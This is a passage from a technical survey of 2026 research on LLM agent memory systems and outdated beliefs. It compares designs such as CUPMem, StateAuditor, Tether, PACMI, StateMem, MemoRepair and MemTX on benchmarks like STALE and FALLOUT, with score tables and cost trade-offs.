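The gains are largest when a question names the old belief, because the software can then look up its status. A practical request doesn't mention the belief, so the model has to work out which facts about the user's life are relevant. CUPMem scored 32% on same-attribute conflicts, well below the 71% scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the whole history without any such software.

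The benchmark may also overrate a system that gives up beliefs easily. The old belief is out of date in all 400 scenarios, so a system that called every old belief doubtful would pass all the direct questions and probably most of the loaded ones. Park and colleagues criticised earlier tests of withdrawn evidence for the same weakness. CUPMem's scores don't show how often it retires a belief that still holds. CUPMem is also limited by its fixed list of areas and slots, as the researchers acknowledge, although they drew up the list without using the benchmark's scenarios. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario to run, compared with about $0.02 for LightMem.

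### Newer models and other remedies

*TRACE* (September 2026) reports results on the 200 propagated conflicts for three other models. In this version, an agent leaves a team after hearing the old statement and returns after the team has heard the new one. With ordinary retrieval, Qwen3.5-122B scored 28.3%, DeepSeek v4 Flash 22.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 70.3%. TRACE's two-stage search for undermined records raised these scores to 52.3%, 54.4% and 88.8%.

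Gemini 3 Flash with plain retrieval scored far higher than the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on propagated conflicts in the original test. The smaller model may have benefited from reading a short selection of records instead of 150,000 tokens. The two tests also used different models to grade the answers, so the scores are not directly comparable.

One of the Qwen cases shows that a model can recognise a change and still not use it in its advice. A user who was always asleep by 10:30 p.m. takes an evening shift at a bookstore and now gets home after midnight. Later, the landlord offers a $100 rent reduction if the user locks the courtyard gate at exactly 10:15 every night. With ordinary retrieval, the model correctly said that the bedtime had changed, but its advice on the offer was about the safety of going outside at night. With TRACE, which had removed the old bedtime from the retrieved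 records, it advised against signing because of the evening shift.

The TRACE researchers also ran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 of the scenarios. It scored 80.6% overall and 75% on practical requests, compared with 43% on propagated conflicts when it ran with GPT-4o-mini in the original test. The smaller model therefore probably caused part of CUPMem's weakness on unprompted use, though the two tests used different samples, set-ups and graders. CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as ordinary retrieval.

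*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) offers another explanation for the weakness. An answer can depend on an old belief without stating it, as when a list of weekend ideas assumes that the user still lives in Seattle. A model that checks each draft answer for outdated claims before the user sees it can therefore miss the problem. When Sun and He had GPT-5.5 check drafts for outdated assumptions, it found the relevant one in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to loaded questions, but in only 38% of answers to practical requests.

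Their program, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed in the user's life and checks the draft against each change. For each change, a model has to quote the old statement and the new one. Ordinary code then verifies that both quotations match stored records and that the new record is later. The code can't verify that the new statement replaces the old one, so the model has to judge that.

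Sun and He ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts and GPT-5.5 proposing the changes and making the final repairs. StateAuditor raised the score from 39.5% with retrieval alone to 73.6%. On practical requests, it scored 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and 75.5% for propagated ones. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, which might have favoured its own repairs, but a Gemini model gave almost the same result, 73.8%. An earlier version of StateAuditor, which didn't require quoted changes, scored 68.6%. Giving that version the same extra evidence and model calls added only 0.6 points, so most of the 5-point gain over it came from identifying the changes explicitly.

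| Source | Model that answers | Method | Scenarios | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STALE* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | All 400 | 55.2% |
| *STALE* | GPT-4o-mini | CUPMem | All 400 | 68.0% |
| Sun and He | Claude Sonnet 5 | Retrieval | All 400 | 39.5% |
| Sun and He | Claude Sonnet 5, repaired by GPT-5.5 | StateAuditor | All 400 | 73.6% |
| *TRACE* | Gemini 3 Flash | Retrieval | 200 propagated | 70.3% |
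| *TRACE* | Gemini 3 Flash | TRACE | 200 propagated | 88.8% |
| *TRACE* | Qwen3.5-122B | TRACE | 200 propagated | 52.3% |
| *TRACE* | Qwen3.5-122B | CUPMem | 60 propagated | 80.6% |

None of these runs includes the strongest models of late 2026. Even among the models tested, scores vary so much that a result reflects both the model and the memory design, and it is risky to credit either one alone.

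Sun and He also measured how often their program doubts beliefs that are still true, which STALE can't measure. On a separate set of 277 test items, the earlier version wrongly treated current facts as outdated 5% to 58% of the time, depending on the kind of item. The final version cut this to between 0% and 5% and still detected 87.5% of the real changes. But it altered 80% of the answers that needed no correction, mostly by adding a question to confirm something with the user. Other models judged more than half of those questions unnecessary. When Sun and He allowed only repairs and no questions, the program altered 3% of such answers, and its score on STALE fell by about one point, to 72.3%.

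## Tether: writing down what each check rested on

CUPMem and StateAuditor both rely on a model to guess which old beliefs a new fact undermines, because nobody records everyday connections such as the fact that cycling requires two working legs. In software publishing, such connections are usually written down. For example, a build file lists the libraries that a service uses, and a signature identifies a key. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues described Tether, a memory that saves these connections with the result of each check, and tested it on agents that publish software and other linked objects.

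### A notice about one object, a request for another

In one of their simulated histories, a user pastes a list of software components into the first session. According to the list, version 2 of a library called grouse uses version 3 of a model called aspen, and a key called onyx signed aspen. The agent checks all three, they pass, and it saves the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that onyx has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse.

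The search for records about grouse finds the saved pass but nothing about onyx, and the notice mentioned neither grouse nor aspen. An agent with an ordinary memory that stores facts separately published grouse without checking it, along with two other objects whose support had failed elsewhere.

The rule in these simulations is stricter than the one for library L. An object passes only if nothing is wrong with the object itself and everything it directly rests on also passes:

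pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here own(v) is false if, for example, v is a revoked key, and u₁ to uₙ are the exact versions that v rests on. The formula has no "or", so a library fails if a key it rests on is revoked, even if a backup key is still valid. The researchers define an object's distance d as the number of steps to the nearest failed object. After the revocation, d is 0 for onyx, 1 for aspen and 2 for grouse.

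### The locality argument

A more capable model would not necessarily avoid this mistake. The argument has five steps:

1. The store holds a pass for grouse. Imagine two versions of the store, identical except that one also records the revocation of onyx.
2. The user asks for grouse, and the search returns the same records from both stores, none of them about onyx.
3. If the memory passes on stored records unchanged, the agent reads the same text in both cases, so it makes the same decision (or has the same odds of each decision).
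4. Publishing is wrong in one case, and holding grouse back is wrong in the other.
5. To be right in both, the agent has to check grouse, which is the work that the memory was meant to save.

So either the search has to return different records, or something with access to the whole store has to change what the agent reads about grouse. Wang and colleagues chose the second. They noticed that when the agent checks grouse, the list of components is usually in front of it, so it can easily save what the result rests on. But by the time the bad news about onyx arrives, grouse is long out of view.

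In practice the search often misses the failure. With the ordinary memory, the agents decided whether to publish 975 failing objects without running a check, while the memory still showed those objects as passing. For 657 of these, the retrieved records contained nothing about the failed object upstream, and the agents published 645. For the other 318, the records did mention the failed object, and the agents still published 199, so seeing the evidence helped but often didn't stop them.

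### One extra field

Tether starts from an ordinary store of one-sentence records. A check record gives the result that the checking tool returned for one exact version of an object, stored as *true* (passed), *false* (failed) or *null* (not established). Tether adds a derived_from field, whose entries are dependency edges to the exact versions that the result rests on. For grouse the field contains version 3 of aspen, and for aspen it contains onyx.

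After each session, a model reads the transcript and a few old records and writes the new ones. Tether's instructions to the model differ from the ordinary memory's by one paragraph, which explains the new field. The model may record a pass only if it came from the tool, not from the model's own reasoning.

Before the agent reads anything, an ordinary program follows the edges through the entire store, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond per request. It treats a version as bad if its own record is false or null, or if any record mentions a higher version of the same object. The agent sees null in place of any pass that rests on a bad version, directly or through other objects. Nothing else changes, and the agent never sees the edges.

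In the two-key example, Tether would be safe but would repeat checks unnecessarily. If the records for S, L and the keys are linked in this way, then on Wednesday the program finds that K1 has failed and withdraws the passes for L and S, because it cannot record that K2 is enough. The agent checks S again and the tool returns a pass. If the new record still leads back to K1, Tether withdraws the new pass at the next request, and the agent has to repeat the check each time. On Thursday the same procedure correctly leads the agent to hold S back.

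### Unsettled instead of deleted

A null result and a missing record mean the same thing to an agent deciding whether to publish grouse, because neither is a pass it can rely on. The difference matters inside the store because aspen's record holds the edge from aspen to onyx. If the program deleted that record, it would remove the only path from grouse to onyx, and grouse would show as passing again.

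A result of *false* would be too strong, because no tool has reported that grouse fails. A withdrawn object may still be sound, for instance if the program acted on a newer version of a component that changes nothing for the older one. Null corresponds to Doyle's OUT, and a check can settle whether grouse fails.

The program also recomputes the withdrawals at every request and never saves them. When it saved them in a test, as a conventional cascade would, the agents published 2.0% of the failing objects downstream of a failure instead of 0.3%. The model that writes the records read the saved nulls as if a session had reported them, changed some back to true, and more often left a failed object's own record as a pass. Keeping the program's conclusions separate from what people and tools reported avoided this.

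### The FALLOUT benchmark

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of invented worlds whose objects depend on one another. In some worlds, keys sign models that libraries use. Others link datasets to research papers, or batches of material to finished parts. The dependencies form chains, trees, diamonds or hubs. In a hub, one object supports 11 to 13 others.

Later, a key's holder may revoke it, a new version may replace an old one, or a range of versions may fail. The user may ask the agent to confirm the failure or may mention it while asking for something else. Sometimes nobody reports the failure, and the agent finds it only through its own check. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the dependencies it breaks.

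A model plays the user from a script and is not told what the experiment is about. An agent without memory holds each conversation once, and every memory system then processes the same transcripts, so differences in the results come from the memory systems. Ordinary code calculates which objects really pass.

The user periodically asks an agent to publish three to five objects. The agent can list them, check them, and publish or hold each one. Each check costs one unit and returns pass or fail without a reason. In the main condition, the agent is told to reuse what is already established in memory and check only the rest. The main dataset has 60 worlds, 720 requests and 2,903 objects to decide on.

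OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with reasoning turned off, filled every role from the simulated user to the agent. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) places it in the company's lower tier, at $0.10 per million input tokens. The percentages therefore come from a small, cheap model in mostly synthetic worlds.

### What the agents published

The table gives the percentage of failing objects that the agents published. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts short facts and updates or deletes old ones. A-Mem saves each message as a note with links to related notes. Graphiti is the program behind Zep. The plain fact memory is Tether without the edges.

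| Memory | The failed object itself | One step downstream | Two steps | Three or more | All downstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 1.2% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7% | 40.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 0.8% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 10.5% | 8.7% | 0.83 |
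| Tether | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agents handled the failed object itself well, because the notice mentioned it. They did worse on objects one step away, and worse still on more distant ones. Agents with Tether published 4 of the 1,364 failing downstream objects, while those with plain facts published 844. The Tether agents also made 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything.

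Any memory can save checks by giving up safety, so the two have to be judged together. An agent could save 37% of its checks by using plain facts for a random subset of requests and checking everything for the rest. Failing objects that it published would then make up about 15% of all the objects it decided on, compared with 0.5% for Tether. Mem0 did worse than such a random mixture, and A-Mem and Graphiti did only slightly better.

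The instructions also changed the results. On a smaller dataset, agents with plain facts published 40.5% of the failing objects downstream when they had no rule about reusing memory, 66.5% under the main rule, and 89.5% when told to trust any recorded pass. With Tether, the figure never exceeded 0.4%.

Most of Tether's remaining errors came from notices that the user mentioned in passing. In 11 of the 15 unsafe publications, the writer recorded the user's main request but left the failed object marked as passed. In the other four, it never recorded that something upstream had failed, so the program had nothing to follow.

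### What went wrong with the other memories

Graphiti missed updates even to the failed object itself. It stores each fact as a link between two entities, and "onyx has been revoked" may contain only one. Of 240 revocations, 56 produced no fact about the revoked object. Of the 184 earlier facts stating that such an object had passed, Graphiti marked only 90 as ended. The rest still appeared current, and agents acted on them.

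A-Mem gave the agent 16 times as much text as Tether, and that text included the failed object for over 99% of the affected objects. The agents mostly treated it as background and checked anyway, which kept them fairly safe but saved little work. In a separate test, agents told to rely on memory published 37% of the failing objects downstream with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti.

Another benchmark, *MEME*, supports the same conclusion. It tested six memory systems on 100 controlled episodes. When a change to one fact affected others, the systems answered on average 2.9% of the questions correctly. Better prompts and most stronger models did not close the gap. The exception was an agent that kept its memory in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

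### Forgetting everything, or reading everything

A developer could avoid storing edges by withdrawing every recorded pass whenever anything fails. Wang and colleagues tested this and found it as safe as Tether, but the agents made 32% more checks because they rechecked almost every sound object too. FALLOUT probably understates the extra checking, because its failures arrive late and close together. A busy registry might report one every day, and the agent would then end up checking nearly everything. A narrower rule, withdrawing only objects that share a recorded fact with the failed one, caught the objects one step away but missed about half of those further away.

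When both the writer and the agent saw the whole store, the agent's memory text was eight times as long, yet agents with plain facts still published 25% of the failing objects downstream. When the agent instead saw the edges and the records they lead to, with nothing withdrawn, it published 2.6%. The program still followed chains better than the model did, and it used fewer tokens.

### When the connection arrives in a different session

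In the main dataset, the user states what an object rests on in the same message that asks for the check. Real projects are less tidy, so Wang and colleagues made a version in which this information may come one checking session earlier or two later.

| When the user states the connection | True edges recorded | Failing objects published downstream, Tether | Same, plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
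| Before the check | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| After the check | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Nearly all of the damage came from missing edges. Agents published 1 of 370 failing objects where the recorded chain was complete and 40 of 81 where an edge was missing. When the connection came first, the writer recorded all 274 edges whose statement the search had found and none of the 52 whose statement it had missed. When the connection came last, the writer had to reopen an old check record to add the edge, and it often saved the connection as a separate fact instead. The instructions asked it to update a record when the record's standing changes, which a new connection doesn't do. Better instructions might recover some of these edges, as might storing edges on the connections themselves.

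With the connections split up in this way, agents using A-Mem or Graphiti were safer, at 2–3%, than agents using Tether, because they checked nearly everything. But when limited to one check for every two objects, they held back 39% and 31% of the sound, unaffected objects respectively, compared with 5% for agents using Tether.

### How one missing edge spreads

Suppose the writer misses each edge with probability p, independently of the others. A chain of d edges is complete only if the writer caught all of them, so the chance that at least one is missing is

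1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

For p = 10% and d = 3, this is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. So a writer that records nine edges in ten leaves more than a quarter of three-step chains broken, and 52% of seven-step chains.

A broken chain doesn't always lead to a bad release, since the agent may check for other reasons. With a broken chain, the agent is in roughly the same position as one with plain facts. The chance of a bad release is therefore about the chance of a broken chain times the rate of bad releases with plain facts at that distance.

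| Distance | Chain broken (p = 10%) | Plain-fact rate | Expected rate of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 55.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 61.5% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 70.8% | 19.2% |

When the researchers deleted 10% of Tether's edges, agents published 10.5% of the failing objects downstream, which fits these estimates. When they deleted 20%, agents published 21.2%.

False edges did much less harm. When the researchers added 20% spurious edges, agents made twice as many checks on sound objects, but the share of failing objects they published stayed at 0.2–0.3%. Tether doesn't record alternative reasons for a pass, so an extra edge can only add a cause to withdraw it. In AutoResearch's ledger, false links could keep a claim in place after it had lost its real support.

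### Weaker writers

The results depend heavily on the model that writes the records. The researchers repeated the main test with three open-weight models, each of which both wrote the memory and acted on it.

| Model | Plain facts, downstream | Tether, downstream | Tether, failed object itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 61.9% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.8% | 11.4% | 8.4% |
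| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 77.6% | 30.1% | 24.4% |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, while gpt-6-luna missed 1.7%. About half of Qwen's unsafe publications downstream involved a missing edge, and the rest involved a failure that wasn't in the store. Qwen also missed an object's own failure more often with Tether than with plain facts (24.4% against 8.8%). Recording edges may have distracted it, though the experiment doesn't show this. With A-Mem, Graphiti or Mem0, Qwen ignored its memory and checked almost every object, so it published almost nothing that failed.

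DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was cautious even with plain facts. A leading model with reasoning turned on might be even more cautious, and better at following a chain it can see. It would have the same difficulty with objects whose failure never appears in its context, unless it checked them.

### Real advisories

The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for modules written in the Go programming language. They used real library versions that required a flawed version of a module, and made up services that depended on those libraries. Tether's writer recorded 332 of the 334 connections, because the user had pasted each library's list of requirements.

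The advisories were harder. In the Go vulnerability database, an advisory's "affected" field lists the versions of a module that contain the flaw. If the advisory gives a range, the writer has to work out that the version in its store falls inside it. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent's own checks revealed the failure. Agents then published none of the failing objects with Tether, but 62% of the failing downstream objects with plain facts. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, Tether's writer marked an affected version as failed for 1 of 12 advisories, and agents published about two thirds of the modules that contained the flaw with either memory.

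Even after these overlooked advisories, agents with Tether published none of the objects downstream, but the edges to a known failure contributed little to this. Each world also contained the repaired version of the module, and Tether withdraws a pass whenever a higher version of something it rests on is mentioned in the store. Tether had therefore withdrawn the passes before any advisory arrived. Without that rule, agents would have published 54% of the failing objects downstream. The rule adds a lot of checking in a registry where many old versions remain sound, because the agent has to recheck an object that rests on an older version at every request.

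Over the entire replay, agents with Tether used 0.66 checks per object, and 5.6% of the objects they decided on were both failing and published. Agents with A-Mem used 0.99 checks per object, and the share was 2.4%.

### Connections that nobody states

FALLOUT's users always state the connections. *StateGraph*, a memory design with the same lead author, handles cases where they don't. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon, so that a review at 3 p.m. is feasible, and who later mentions a flight that afternoon. StateGraph collects pairs of records that might be connected, for instance because they concern the same event or the user wrote "so we can". A model is then used to judge whether the second record in each pair would still hold if the first no longer did. The link is strict if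 the second would no longer hold, and weak if the first only contributes to it.

When a fact fails, StateGraph withdraws a dependent fact only if the link is strict and no other support remains. So on Wednesday it would keep L, which K2 still supports. The researchers tested it on 50 short cases of their own with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Without the search for other support, the share of facts it wrongly withdrew rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

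Finding the links was much harder than in FALLOUT, where Tether's writer recovered 99.8% of the stated links. Here the score for recovered links, which accounts for both wrong and missed links, was 61.7%. The benchmark is small, the researchers no longer know how many runs their figures combine, and the same model proposes the links and judges them.

The rules also have a gap when evidence has a backup. If both keys are on record when the model judges the links, each link to L is weak, because L would still hold if either key were lost. On Thursday StateGraph would then mark L as uncertain but leave the stored permission to publish S in force, because it doesn't carry changes beyond a weak link.

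### When to check again

A memory like Tether helps an agent only if repeating a check takes more work than remembering its result. Wang and colleagues estimate that Tether becomes worthwhile once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens, or 1,600 if many requests share the same history, counting the tokens used to write and read the memory. Looking up a key on its holder's list takes far fewer, so the agent should look it up each time. Remembering makes more sense for a long security scan or a laboratory test.

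The harm from a mistake matters as much as the price of a check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, point out that a two-month-old address may be good enough for posting printed documents and still need confirming before a valuable shipment. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its permission to publish S is out of date. Declining costs 10 units, a check costs 1, and the check gives the right answer 95% of the time. A bad release costs H units. The expected costs are:

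- publish without checking: 0.05 × H
- decline without checking: 10
- check, then publish after a pass and decline after a failure: 1 + 0.095 × 10 + 0.0025 × H

The check reports a failure in 9.5% of cases and passes a bad release in 0.25%. Publishing at once has the lowest expected loss if H is below about 41, and checking first has the lowest from there to about 3,220. Above that, the agent should decline without checking, because even a pass would leave too much risk. If the check were perfect and nothing else changed, declining outright would never be the best choice.

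The researchers built a program on this principle and compared it with a fixed checking policy that had the same information. In one simulated set of tools, the program cut the cost of checking by 34%, and neither policy let a harmful action through. In another, it cut the cost by 21%, but 7.9% of the actions it considered were harmful ones that it let through. The program needs an estimate of how bad each kind of mistake would be, which someone may have to supply by hand.

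Without such help, agents choose their checks badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six remembered statements and let them look up the sources of two before deciding. One statement banned a discount, but a later record had lifted the ban. In the main run, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents looked up the source of the ban in only about one episode in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki reserved one of the two lookups for that source, the number of decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. An agent doesn't know in advance which source matters, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer statements that limit an option worked about as well in a similar test. Adding the date of the latest source record to each statement made little difference.

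Tether instead uses the store to direct checks. In FALLOUT, agents made 0.92 to 0.98 checks per object downstream of a failure and 0.15 per unaffected object. Wang and colleagues advise checking everything when the store may be missing edges and even one bad release would be unacceptable.

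## PACMI, StateMem and MemTX: repairing what depended on a withdrawn fact

Tether treats every record downstream of a failure as something to check again. This works for release checks, but an agent's memory also holds summaries, plans, past decisions and notes of actions it has already taken. Rechecking can't undo an action, such as a refund the agent has already paid. Several designs from 2026 start from known dependencies and address what should happen to each kind of dependent record.

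### Four states instead of two

PACMI, published in October 2026, stays closest to Doyle's system and describes itself as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. It replaces the labels IN and OUT with four states. When the agent searches its memory, each record's state raises or lowers its score by an amount that depends on whether the question is about the present or the past.

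| State | Meaning | Score, present | Score, past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current reasoning | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Useful mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced its value | −0.22 | +0.12 |

When new evidence arrives, a model compares it with old memories and classifies each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update or a contradiction. Ordinary code then corrects the classifications using fixed rules. A memory that the evidence updates becomes superseded, and the code follows the stored links from it. Records reached by a "supports" link become "needs verification", and those reached by a "used-by" link become "historical only". If several paths reach the same record, it takes whichever of the resulting states is lowest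 in the table.

In *PACMI*'s example, a memory about Hotel X supports a claim that the agent used in a booking decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on January 10. The memory becomes superseded, the claim needs verification, and the decision becomes historical only. Another memory on a similar subject stays active because it doesn't depend on the outdated one. A system that demoted everything resembling the outdated memory would have demoted that one too.

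StateGraph, Wang and colleagues' design for unstated connections, gives each record one of five states: current, stale, uncertain, historical or needs recomputing. The agent may assert only current records as facts. StateGraph also links records to the pending actions that depend on them, so a change to a record can affect an action before the agent carries it out.

### Keeping records that are no longer true

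PACMI never deletes or rewrites a superseded record, because the record is still the right answer to a question about the past. For comparison, the researchers tested a method in which a model rewrites old memories in place. One user had been an accountant before becoming a data scientist, and the model changed "accountant" to "data scientist". When the user later asked which profession came first, the agent answered that the memory didn't specify it. With this method, the agent correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past.

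Keeping old records is risky because they still resemble the questions people ask and can outrank current ones. Suppose a superseded record has a similarity of 0.80 to a question about the present, and an active record has 0.50. Leaving aside small bonuses for recency and topic, the superseded record scores 0.58 and the active one 0.62. The active record ranks higher here, but it would rank lower if the superseded record's similarity were more than 0.34 higher than its own.

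*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, by loading each with a revoked policy and its replacement. Only two systems returned both records, and those two ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. Agents then chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The paper proposes a program between the memory and the agent that withholds a record if it can establish that the record is revoked or conflicts with its replacement. For software releases, withholding a revoked record is safer than lowering its score.

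### A test with a hundred small cases

PACMI introduces a benchmark of 100 cases. Each has six old memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that wrongly assumes the old fact still holds, and one about the past. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PACMI adapts the CUPMem and A-MEM methods for this test.

| Method | Present | False assumption | Past | All 300 questions |
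|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by similarity | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| Retrieval by similarity and recency | 100 | 39 | 95 | 78 |
| Model rewrites old memories | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| CUPMem-style | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| A-MEM-style | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

PACMI gave 3 wrong answers and the A-MEM adaptation gave 29. The difference is statistically significant and comes entirely from questions with a false assumption. For these questions, PACMI uses a separate step in which a model compares the question with the superseded and current facts and warns the answering model if it finds a conflict. Without that step, PACMI's score on these questions fell from 97% to 50%.

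The cascade mattered much less. With it turned off, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The researchers point out that the context had room for five of the seven records and included the new evidence for 98.7% of the questions, so the answering model could usually see what had changed and work out the consequences itself. A cascade might help more in a large store, but this test can't show whether it would.

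The benchmark's annotations supplied the dependency links, and every case has the same chain of one "supports" link and one "used-by" link, so the right states follow mechanically from the links. As the researchers acknowledge, PACMI's perfect score for finding affected records confirms only that the code works. The benchmark also can't detect excessive withdrawals, because it has no record that depends on the outdated fact but should stay active, as "L passes" should on Wednesday. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote and graded the final answers.

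### Marking a figure for recalculation

In StateMem, by Fan and colleagues, one model call per turn extracts facts, rules and decisions, and records which of them derive from others. For example, a research team might plan to hire five external annotators because of an earlier figure of 1,600. If a later turn changes the figure, the model marks the old one as superseded. The Rechecker, a program that doesn't call a model, then follows the recorded links and marks the hiring plan "needs recheck".

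This is the first half of Doyle's relabelling. The second half is a search for another valid reason. StateMem instead passes the marked plan to the answering model with a note of what triggered the mark, and instructs the model to recalculate. It keeps superseded facts for audits but doesn't show them to the answering model.

Fan and colleagues tested it on StateMemBench, which has 234 conversations and 322 questions. The speakers state every dependency, and a program calculates the right answers by replaying the events. Unlike STALE, the benchmark includes control questions whose old answer is still right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models.

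| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Best other memory system | 19.9 | 14.9 |
| Best retrieval method | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| StateMem | 36.3 | 23.3 |
| StateMem without the cascade | 37.3 | 22.2 |

StateMem did clearly better than the alternatives with DeepSeek, but with Qwen it was statistically tied with the best retrieval method. The researchers regard its lead as an upper bound, because its design mirrors the mistakes the benchmark was built around. The cascade again made little difference. In long conversations it marked too much, which lowered accuracy on the control questions by 12.5 points. Marking facts that had been replaced helped most, raising DeepSeek's score from 17.4% to 29.8%.

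A much simpler method did better still on a sample of 60 conversations. The model received the transcript and the retrieved records, listed in order every value that the relevant facts had held, and then answered. With DeepSeek, the method scored between 68% and 75%, depending on the memory system. With Qwen, it scored at least 56.7%, against 28.3% for StateMem on the same conversations. The longest conversations have about 15,000 tokens, so the transcript fits easily in the context. Stored links are more likely to be useful when the history is too long to reread.

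### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deal with larger products of past work, such as summaries, saved tool outputs and reusable procedures. Their software responds to a deletion, a correction or a change in a tool's interface in four steps:

1. It withdraws the changed item and everything that its recorded links reach.
2. It works out whether it can rebuild each withdrawn item from what remains, for instance by repeating a calculation or writing a summary again.
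3. It chooses which items are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds them in order of dependence and returns only those that pass validation tests.

As in Doyle's relabelling, withdrawing everything first prevents outdated items from supporting one another during the repair. The difference is that rebuilding takes work, so the software weighs the value w of each item against its cost c. It chooses the set of items with the largest total of

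w − λc

where λ sets how much cost matters. If it chooses an item, it must also choose every withdrawn item needed to rebuild it. Suppose λ is 0.3, "L passes" has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and the permission to publish S has a value of 3 and a cost of 2. By itself, L scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the software would leave it withdrawn. S scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 but needs L. Together they score 2.2, so the software rebuilds both. Zhao and colleagues prove that a standard network algorithm, minimum cut, always finds the best set.

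MemoRepair was tested on records from two existing benchmarks. Six memory systems without a cascade, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none available, which its first step guarantees if the links are complete. It restored 91–94% as many items as a method that tried to rebuild everything possible, at 57–76% of the cost. Many items stayed withdrawn with both methods. After deletions in one benchmark, the exhaustive method could restore only 5.5% of the candidates.

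The software that creates each item has to record what went into it, and small gaps in those records caused many affected items to be missed. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and 61.8% stayed available when they removed 5%. The chain formula from the discussion of Tether gives roughly these results for a path of about 19 links. So an error rate that is tolerable for a library two steps from its key would be far too high for a large collection of derived procedures.

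### Actions that have already happened

A cascade inside the store can't undo an email or a payment. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the repair to such actions and borrows a rule from databases that a new entry doesn't take effect until the software commits it. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally can't see it until the software has checked its evidence, its dates, any conflict with existing records and the status of whatever it derives from. An agent can't make an irreversible tool call while new tentative records, including its own, are waiting for a decision.

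In the researchers' example, a support agent looks up order 841 and records that the customer is eligible for a refund. If the lookup was wrong and the agent revokes the record, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from it. What it does next depends on the type of record:

- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies until the system can rebuild them from sources that still stand.
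- It logs a duty to reverse any reversible action. It records an irreversible one, such as a refund already paid, as a leaked effect.

MemTX doesn't carry out the reversals itself. The log tells someone that there is damage to repair, which none of Doyle's labels does.

The researchers checked the bookkeeping by running the software through 5.5 million possible states, and the final version broke no rules. The checking had exposed a bug in which an abandoned change failed to trigger the cascade. They also tested MemTX with five models on 90 tasks, including 30 controls where the agent should go ahead. It completed 75.6–95.6% of the tasks, beating eight other methods on four of the models and statistically tying with the best of them on GPT-5.5. In 24 simulated refund episodes, it caused no harmful refund with any model. The method that tied with it on GPT-5.5 caused harm in a quarter of the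 episodes with that model.

MemTX relies on the agent to declare what each new record derives from. In one group of harder tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases with every method. GPT-5.5 copied the text without naming its source, so MemTX had no link to inspect. Language models routinely copy text from one note to another, so this is a serious gap in any design that depends on declared links.

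### An agent that returns to a changed project

Some agents share memory with a team. *TRACE* (September 2026) considers an agent that leaves with a travel plan. While it is away, its teammates replace the hotel, the railway changes the departure time, and nobody settles the pickup. The agent's notes were accurate when it left and are still relevant, but it can no longer act on all of them.

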